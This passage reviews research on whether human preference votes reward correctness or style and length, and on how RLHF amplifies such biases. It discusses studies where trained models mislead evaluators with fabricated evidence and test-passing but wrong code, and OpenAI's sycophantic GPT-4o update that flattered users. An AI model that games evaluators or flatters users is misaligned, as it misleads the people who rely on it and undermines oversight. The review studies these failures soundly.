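Chatbot Arena voters don't rate accuracy, so two groups of researchers later added ratings of the responses they had voted on. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used about 5,200 single-message conversations from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties and balanced across kinds of request. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on 28 properties such as politeness and relevance, and a script counted their words. To identify errors, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote a reference answer, then listed the minor, moderate and severe errors in each response. Four of the researchers agreed with 85.1% of the errors it detected.

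The researchers then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on the rest. They did this separately for each kind of request and averaged the results. They also had 32 language models choose between the same answers.

| Who chose | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 49.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
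| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.1% | 58.0% | 76.2% |
| Highest of the other 31 models | 50.5% | 55.7% | 65.3% |

All else equal, human voters would choose the answer with fewer severe errors about 63% of the time. Moderate errors made little difference, and minor errors made none. Li and colleagues conclude that humans are less sensitive to errors than advanced models.

The comparison is unfair to the humans because GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and served as one of the judges. It will probably miss the same errors in both roles, so its choices are bound to fit its own labels well. The highest figure for any other model is 65.3%, barely above the human 62.9%. Mistakes in the labels would also make the voters look less sensitive to errors than they are. The regression can't distinguish voters who noticed an error and didn't mind from voters who never noticed it.

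How much errors mattered to voters depended on the request. On questions that called for knowledge, voters most rewarded having fewer severe errors, followed by length. On requests for advice, the three properties they rewarded most were rich information, length and good formatting. When users expressed an opinion, voters most rewarded answers that supported it.

### Votes on mathematical and logical explanations

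Correctness should matter most in mathematics and logic. Movva and colleagues left such questions out of their search for features, but *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) deals almost entirely with them. It uses 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a smaller set with human votes. Three language models scored each rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies an answer, on 12 attributes, and the three lead authors scored a random sample.

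The researchers trained a set of decision trees to predict the votes from these scores, then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features, to rank the attributes by influence. Two sets of questions and four sources of scores gave eight rankings, which the researchers present instead of coefficients. Correctness was among the five most influential attributes in all eight and came first in three. Completeness was in the top five in seven and plausibility in five.

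Plausibility here means that the reasoning sounds right "regardless of truth", so in principle the study separates being right from seeming right. In practice, the scoring models may not be able to tell them apart. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o gave full marks for both correctness and plausibility to a chosen rationale that contains an algebraic error and reaches a wrong answer. As with the truthfulness labels that Sharma and colleagues used, such mistakes can make a preference for plausible reasoning look like a preference for correct reasoning.

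The lead authors' scores offer some protection against this. Correctness came first in their ranking on the MT-Bench questions and fourth on the larger Chatbot Arena set, behind completeness, plausibility and arithmetic accuracy. However, arithmetic accuracy is a form of correctness, and a method that divides credit among related features can lower the rank of each.

### Experts and crowd voters

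Clinicians chose the answer they rated more accurate about 97% of the time when their ratings differed, while an advantage in severe errors raised an arena answer's chances only to 63%. Much of this gap could come from how the two figures were measured, rather than from experts caring more about errors than crowd voters do. The 97% is based on the clinicians' own ratings, with no other properties of the answers held fixed. The 63% is based on a model's labels and holds 28 other properties fixed.

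There are still good reasons to expect a difference between experts and Arena voters, since experts can recognise errors that other people can't. When NVIDIA built HelpSteer2, it removed prompts that contained code because its annotators lacked the expertise to judge them, and it gave annotators an "unsure" box for claims they couldn't verify. Chatbot Arena has no such safeguards. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check answers that Arena voters had judged, they found signs that the voters miss errors. Because both groups judged the same answers, this is better evidence than a comparison between MOOVE and Chatbot Arena, whose answers differ.

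Correctness can be hard to judge even for experts. Accuracy was among the criteria MOOVE's clinicians agreed on least. By contrast, HelpSteer2's annotators agreed most on correctness and helpfulness, even before NVIDIA improved the process and filtered the data. This is probably because the clinicians had harder questions, which often lacked details that could change the right answer.

The rating task may also change how people vote. Scoring two answers for accuracy first, as HelpSteer2's annotators did, gives raters a reason to check the facts before choosing between them, while arena voters only have to click on the better answer. Preferences collected alongside accuracy scores may therefore overstate how much correctness counts in ordinary votes, for both experts and crowdworkers. A platform could measure this effect by asking a random half of its voters to rate accuracy before voting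 and comparing their choices with the other half's.

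## Experiments that change style or correctness and hold the other fixed

Some evidence suggests that looking for errors changes how people rate an answer overall. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups of crowdworkers, only one of which also checked the answers for specific errors. That group's scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error, which Hosking and colleagues attribute to priming. However, that group's scores were compared with the same workers' error labels, while the other group's scores were compared with somebody else's. People's scores would normally correlate more strongly with their own labels even if checking for errors had no effect on the scores.

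Several research groups have edited answers, adding errors to good ones or altering the tone, references or length, to see whether people's judgments change.

### What an edit can isolate

A regression on existing votes can't show whether raters prefer longer answers for their length or for the extra content that usually comes with it. In an experiment, researchers make two versions of an answer and assign them to raters at random. The raters and questions are then the same on average for both versions, so a difference in the judgments must come from the edit.

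The measured difference in preference comes from the whole edit, which may have changed more than the researchers intended. Hosking and colleagues told some models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The models then refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%. Their remaining answers tended to be shorter, so they also made fewer claims that could be wrong. Length is even harder to isolate, because any added words also change the answer's content or style.

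### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied both correctness and style, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. Each set of six had one correct answer, three with factual errors of increasing severity, one with spelling mistakes and one with grammatical mistakes. Minor factual errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, and major ones were false facts and bad suggestions. Wu and Aji then checked every answer and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

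Wu and Aji compared every pair in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, and 20 people with master's degrees, whom they call experts. The experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings. If two answers have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of answer A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

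where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. The table uses this formula to convert the ratings into the expected score of a correct 100-word answer against six alternatives. All the alternatives except the first also have about 100 words.

| Alternative answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but about 50 words | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
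| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowdworkers' ratings more than adding several major errors did. Their ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one. The experts' ratings imply a score of only 31% for the same answer.

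In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers rated answers with major factual errors and answers with grammatical mistakes almost equally, while experts strongly preferred the ungrammatical answers. GPT-4 preferred answers with major factual errors to ungrammatical ones (63%), but rated short correct answers above both. Wu and Aji therefore generalise too far when they conclude, in both the original and the version published in 2025, that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones.

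The crowdworkers' figures are all fairly close to 50%, and their agreement with the experts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08). Some of them may not have been paying attention, despite a compulsory 20-second wait before they could answer. Random votes would pull every figure toward 50% but wouldn't change which flaw hurt an answer most, so the ranking of the flaws is more informative than the percentages. Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so small differences between the experts' figures are unreliable.

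Some of the minor errors were also almost impossible to recognise. One answer about stress recommends meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen", and a reader would have no particular reason to doubt that he exists. The major errors were easier to spot; for example, another answer to the same question recommends ten cups of coffee a day.

A 50-word answer usually contains less advice than a longer one, so the effect of length is partly an effect of content. But length also affected judgments of accuracy. In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Based on the accuracy ratings alone, long correct answers would score 63% against short correct ones among crowdworkers and 69% among experts, although neither kind contained a factual error. The crowdworkers rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors as almost equally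 accurate.

### How confident answers hide errors

Hosking and colleagues started with a regression instead of editing texts. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding a chatbot's scope (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

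Refusals lowered the overall scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less, and Hosking and colleagues conclude that the scores under-represent both. The four types of error that made no difference were also the rarest.

Factual errors may have a low weight partly because they are harder to spot than refusals. The annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other type of error (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals). If they missed many factual errors, the regression would underestimate how much these errors matter to people who notice them.

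A small manipulation in this part of the study tested whether annotators could judge each type of error separately. The researchers paired some texts with an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an output is irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements. The annotators still marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction. This is direct evidence of a halo effect, which MOOVE's clinicians may also have shown.

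In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied tone and vocabulary by giving five models one of four hidden instructions or none. The instructions were to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language and technical terms, or to use short words as if talking to a child. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts for errors. The researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates, since the instructions could have changed those too. The table gives the percentage of texts with each type of error, excluding refusals.

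| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented request, crowdworkers | Misrepresented request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers, who had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, found less than a third as many in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. They flagged one assertive text for every 11 that the researchers flagged, but more than one cautious text for every two.

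Complexity had no such effect. The crowdworkers found about the same number of factual errors in complex texts as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

The researchers' figures come from small samples. If they divided their 300 texts evenly among the five conditions, each percentage represents about 6 to 15 faulty texts. The gap between the two counts was 5.4 points for cautious texts and 22.3 points for assertive ones. By a rough calculation, the 17-point difference between those gaps has a standard error of about 8 points. So assertiveness probably hides errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

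The effect on overall quality scores was smaller. The cautious texts scored lowest, while the assertive and complex ones scored only slightly higher than the texts written without an instruction. Perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the texts, but, as with a regression on votes, this could be because good answers sound more assertive or because an assertive tone makes answers seem good.

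### Longer explanations and added references

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. A model chose its answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, then explained it in nine ways, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

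In this experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. Every question appeared about equally often with each kind of explanation, so answers with long explanations were no more likely to be right.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length made a difference than if it made none. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence above the bare statement was stronger, with a Bayes factor over 100. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effects.

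Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a correct answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

Most participants knew little about the topics. In the multiple-choice experiments, they gave their own answers. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time. The result therefore applies best to readers who can't judge the content of an explanation. Experts might learn more from a long explanation.

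Expressed confidence also had a strong effect, even though it carried no information about correctness here, because each answer could appear with any level of confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Tone can therefore help people judge correctness if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, and a ranking that held tone fixed would remove some of that information.

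*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested labels that show chatbot users how reliable a response is, also found that participants had trouble recognising correct answers. They rated correct responses as only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones (3.78 against 3.63, or 0.16 standard deviations). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correct response would be rated higher than an incorrect one about 55% of the time. Once participants learned which responses were correct, however, correctness affected their perceptions more than anything else the researchers varied, so they evidently cared about it.

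Researchers can vary citations more cleanly than length, because they can add a citation without changing the text. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the replies. Each reply had at most three sentences and zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

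Ding and colleagues found that citations increased trust even when they were random, though relevant citations increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. The study measured trust rather than votes, but its result makes it more plausible that irrelevant citations helped answers win in Search Arena. The experiment did not hold everything else fixed, since searching for links slightly delayed the reply, and slower answers won more often on Scale AI's Showdown.

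*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also tested fake references, along with rich formatting and inserted factual errors. The researchers compared judgments with and without each change, which needs no answer key. They report that both human and LLM judges were vulnerable to these changes, to varying degrees.

### Reversing which answer is longer

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the preferences of lawyers, who are better placed than most raters to judge content. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 legal tasks and was instructed to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between responses with different intended levels of quality.

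The lawyers chose the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time. That response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer response would have scored 99.3%. The lawyers clearly didn't choose by length alone, but their 66.9% could come from recognising quality, a moderate preference for length, or both.

Comparing small and large differences in length didn't help separate these explanations. The lawyers chose the intended winner 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (over 961 words).

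Yang and colleagues therefore reversed which response was longer. They left each excellent response unchanged and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent response and $w_B$ is the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The weaker response was then longer by as much as it had previously been shorter.

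Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before. They chose the excellent response in 43.7% of the new pairs, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1). The drop was larger when the weaker response was intermediate (from 74.4% to 42.8%) than when it was good (from 64.2% to 45.0%).

To estimate the contribution of length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered:

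$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ is the contribution of everything else. $L$ is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for $Q$. If the two responses had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time. About 66% of that response's original advantage over chance is associated with length, with a confidence interval of 44% to 94%.

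Yang and colleagues warn that this is not an estimate of length bias. A model that has to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000 can discuss more legal issues, and some of the added material may be useful. The rewritten response may then have won because it was better, even though the instructions still called for intermediate quality. The formula would count that improvement toward $L$. Rewriting to a target length could also have improved or worsened the response in other ways.

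Cutting the excellent response instead might remove some of the analysis that made it excellent. Coverage is part of quality in legal work, so neither edit can change length alone. The experiment also can't measure how much the lawyers valued correctness, because the intended quality levels are only instructions to a model and nobody established which responses were legally right.

### Effects on preference and on perceived accuracy

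The next table lists the main results. The percentages from Wu and Aji are expected scores that count a tie as half a win, so they aren't strictly comparable with the percentages from the lawyers' forced choices.

| Change or comparison | Raters | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against several major errors | Crowdworkers; experts | Preference | 59%; 83% for the correct answer |
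| 100 words against 50, both correct | Crowdworkers; experts | Preference | 67%; 68% for the longer answer |
| Weaker legal response becomes the longer one | Lawyers | Preference | Choice of the excellent response falls from 70.3% to 43.7% |
| 100 words against 50, both correct | Crowdworkers; experts | Accuracy | 63%; 69% for the longer answer |
| Assertive tone instead of cautious | Crowdworkers | Accuracy | Texts flagged for factual errors fall from 7.1% to 2.2% |
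| Correct answer against wrong one, long explanations | Online participants | Accuracy | Correct answer gets the higher estimate 54% of the time |
| Citations added, including random ones | Online participants | Trust | Trust increases |

Only the first three rows measure preference. The first two use the same raters and questions, so they compare correctness and length most directly. An extra 50 words mattered more than several major errors to the crowdworkers, but less to the experts.

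Correctness and style are hard to separate when style changes how accurate an answer seems. If a voter chooses a false answer because its assertive tone makes it seem true, the vote would count as an effect of style in an experiment on preference, even though the voter was trying to choose the correct answer. Telling voters to ignore style wouldn't help much, because they don't know that it influenced them, but giving them a way to check the facts might.

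These experiments can't show how often this happens on an arena. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and Ding and colleagues limited the replies to three sentences. An arena voter can read a much longer answer and run any code it contains. Both studies also showed people one answer at a time, whereas an arena voter sees two and can notice a mistake when they contradict each other.

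### Older answers and current models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. They deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

We can infer little about current models from those error rates. The penalty for bad grammar is also less relevant now, because leading models rarely make grammatical mistakes. The findings about readers' reactions should apply better, because people still can't easily check an unfamiliar claim and an assertive tone still makes it sound more reliable. If current models make fewer errors, voters have fewer to miss, but they may miss a larger proportion if the remaining errors are harder to recognise.

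The best recent evidence is about length, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench judged work by a 2026 model. But that evidence comes from legal documents that often differed by hundreds of words, and a preference for longer legal analysis may not extend to answers to short factual questions in a chat.

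## Human approval compared with known answers, before and after training on it

When researchers know the right answer, they can measure how often people prefer or accept a wrong one. Preferring and accepting are different, because someone who accepts a wrong answer on its own may still reject it when a better one is beside it. Some researchers also train a model on human preferences and check whether its answers become more correct or only more popular.

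### Programmers choosing between ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources. They found errors in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%.

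ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. The same study's small experiment on how programmers judge such answers remains more relevant. Twelve participants, mostly students, read ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to the same question in the same font and layout. They rated both for correctness and other qualities, then chose one. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, and could run code and search the web except for Stack Overflow.

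Participants preferred the human answer in 65% of 56 comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

The 77% is easy to misread because ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Even if participants had chosen at random, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. About 27% of all choices (0.35 × 0.77) went to a wrong ChatGPT answer, which is a more useful figure. If each question came up equally often, participants chose ChatGPT's answer about 43% of the time when it was wrong and 21% when it was right. Programmers are unlikely to prefer errors, and with only eight questions, the difference may just reflect how good the human answers to each one were. The published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of comparisons (34.82% of 56 is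 19.5), so these figures are approximate.

In interviews afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants said correctness influenced their preferences most. Seven said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations were logical, comprehensive and easy to read, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. As in the experiments on assertive tone, style seems to have affected choices partly by making wrong answers look right.

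### Surge AI's audit of arena votes

Surge AI audited 500 votes from LMArena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, a result it presents under the heading "52% Wrong".

In one of its two examples, voters preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one over an answer that correctly pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan has 117, so at equal depth the rectangular pan holds about 1.8 times as much. In the other example, voters preferred an answer that misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

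These examples show that wrong answers can win, but the audit is poor evidence of how often they do. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew the original result, or how it treated ties and prompts with no right answer. It also gives no measurements to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

The 52% disagreement rate is also surprisingly high. If neither the voters nor the reviewers declared any ties, random votes would have disagreed with the reviewers 50% of the time. Chiang and colleagues' fact-checkers disagreed with Chatbot Arena voters on only 17% to 27% of pairs. Surge AI may have sampled unusually difficult or contested votes, counted ties as disagreements, or applied a different standard of quality.

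Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voting. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, public benchmarks help Surge AI sell research, data and evaluation products. Arena also has a commercial interest, since its leaderboard is its core asset. Arena doesn't appear to have answered the audit publicly.

In 2026, however, Arena launched a leaderboard with a factuality adjustment for text and search models, announced in *Factuality in the Arena*. The adjustment's usefulness for identifying voters' mistakes depends on how reliably Arena can tell which claims are true.

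### How much of the reward came from length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot against a reward model, is another way to find out what preference labels reward. The changes in the chatbot's answers show which features raised the score.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets to examine how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. RLCD has no human labels. A model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions to make one of them worse.

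Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared the average rewards within each group. Length can explain very little, if any, of an improvement within a group. They attributed the rest of the gain in reward to the shift towards longer answers.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain from length |
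|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 98.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 46.6% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 72.8% |

Answer lengths before and after training barely overlapped for WebGPT and Stack, so few groups contained enough answers from both before and after training to compare them well. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, which kept the answers more similar. Length still accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD.

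They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human judges preferred answers from the model trained this way to those from the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On the other two datasets, training on length alone did slightly better than ordinary training.

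Those judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained only for length wrote 118 tokens on average. The researchers also had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed more than the length of the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive.

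### Why training can magnify a small preference

The people who labelled WebGPT preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, so despite the 98%, they cared about much besides length. WebGPT's labels favoured length least of the three datasets, yet length contributed more to its reward gain than to the other two.

One reason is that training turns a weak tendency in the labels into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that a model is equally likely to write either of two answers, which differ only in length, and that raters prefer the longer one 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an accurate reward model would score the longer answer higher by

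$$\ln\left(\frac{0.557}{0.443}\right) \approx 0.23$$

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible solution changes the odds of writing the longer answer as follows:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{long})}{p_{\text{new}}(\text{short})} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\text{long})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{short})} \times e^{(r_{\text{long}}-r_{\text{short}})/\lambda}$$

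Here $r$ is the reward. Singhal and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.04$ in their standard setup. With that value, the odds would rise from 1 to about 300, so the model would write the longer answer 99.7% of the time. Even with their stronger penalty of 0.12, it would do so 87% of the time. Real training doesn't usually reach this solution, but it moves the model in that direction.

Training can magnify a preference for correct answers in the same way, but only if the model can produce them. A reward for being right can't teach a model a fact it doesn't know, but almost any model can write a longer answer. Suppose that, under the labels, being correct adds 4 points to an answer's score and being longer adds 1. If training makes every answer longer but raises the share of correct answers by only 5 percentage points, the average gain is 1 point from length and 0.2 from correctness. Length then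 accounts for 83% of the improvement in score, despite its lower weight.

The results for Stack fit this explanation. Singhal and colleagues point out that the original model's answers there were already close to the maximum length, so they could not get much longer. The share of the gain that comes from length therefore depends on what the model can still change, as well as on what people prefer. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick's long, heavily formatted answers suggest that this style wins votes, but for the same reason they don't show how much weight voters gave it.

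The reward model can distort preferences further. In the WebGPT experiment, it predicted only 61.5% of human choices correctly, but its scores for different answers to the same prompt had a 0.72 correlation with length. That doesn't prove it overvalued length, because answers from one model may differ mainly in length. But Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence during training and found that it had almost none on most pairs. Where it was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher, including in most cases where it was confident but wrong. Length seems to have been easier to learn than whatever else influenced the raters.

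A reward model can learn more than this from some datasets. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model wrote shorter answers than before, averaging 148 tokens. The automatic judges preferred these to the answers from ordinary training 57% of the time. The same approach failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

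### Evaluators' mistakes before and after training

Reward is only a prediction of what people will approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate a model's answers before and after its training, on tasks with known solutions.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

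Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They had noticed that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, trained on judgments of arguments | Reading, trained on Arena votes | Programming |
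|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The false positive rate in the bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison fairer, because the evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions.

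Even before training, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of these wrong answers. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators made mistakes in more than half of all their evaluations, which is worse than random guessing. They were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

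The trained reading model wrote more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but none of the evaluator's own tests revealed its errors. Controlling for length and formatting would not account for most of these changes.

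### A disputed setup, and training that improved accuracy

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut off each passage after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage.

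The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether it did. In this setup, training could improve the persuasiveness of an argument much more easily than its accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to check long sources. The human evaluators had the passage, though three minutes is too short to read most of it. Time pressure can explain why an evaluator would miss evidence in the passage, but a reward model that isn't shown the passage can't use any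 of that evidence.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model based on Arena votes. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they left out the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the full passage.

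This is good evidence that preference training can improve accuracy. A reward model trained on ordinary votes favoured correct answers strongly enough to train another model to give them, at least when the reward model could compare the answers with the source. However, much of its ability to recognise correct answers may have come from Llama's earlier training rather than from the votes.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether people would have accepted more or fewer of the remaining wrong answers. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original results still show that people accept more wrong answers when training makes the answers more convincing without making them more accurate, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this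 effect.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The best-known example from a commercial product involves agreeableness, which preference datasets also tend to reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

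According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

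According to this account, user feedback probably contributed, but it has not been shown to be the cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label because the user rates a single answer without seeing an alternative.

However, the tests before release did include direct comparisons. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used the product. The results suggested users liked the model. Some expert testers had reported its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

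OpenAI gives no figures for how strongly users preferred agreeable answers or how much weight the new reward carried. The model's behaviour can't reveal them either, because language models easily become more agreeable. Even a slight preference in the ratings could have produced a large change once the main reward no longer limited it.

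## What agreement with human votes shows about a judge

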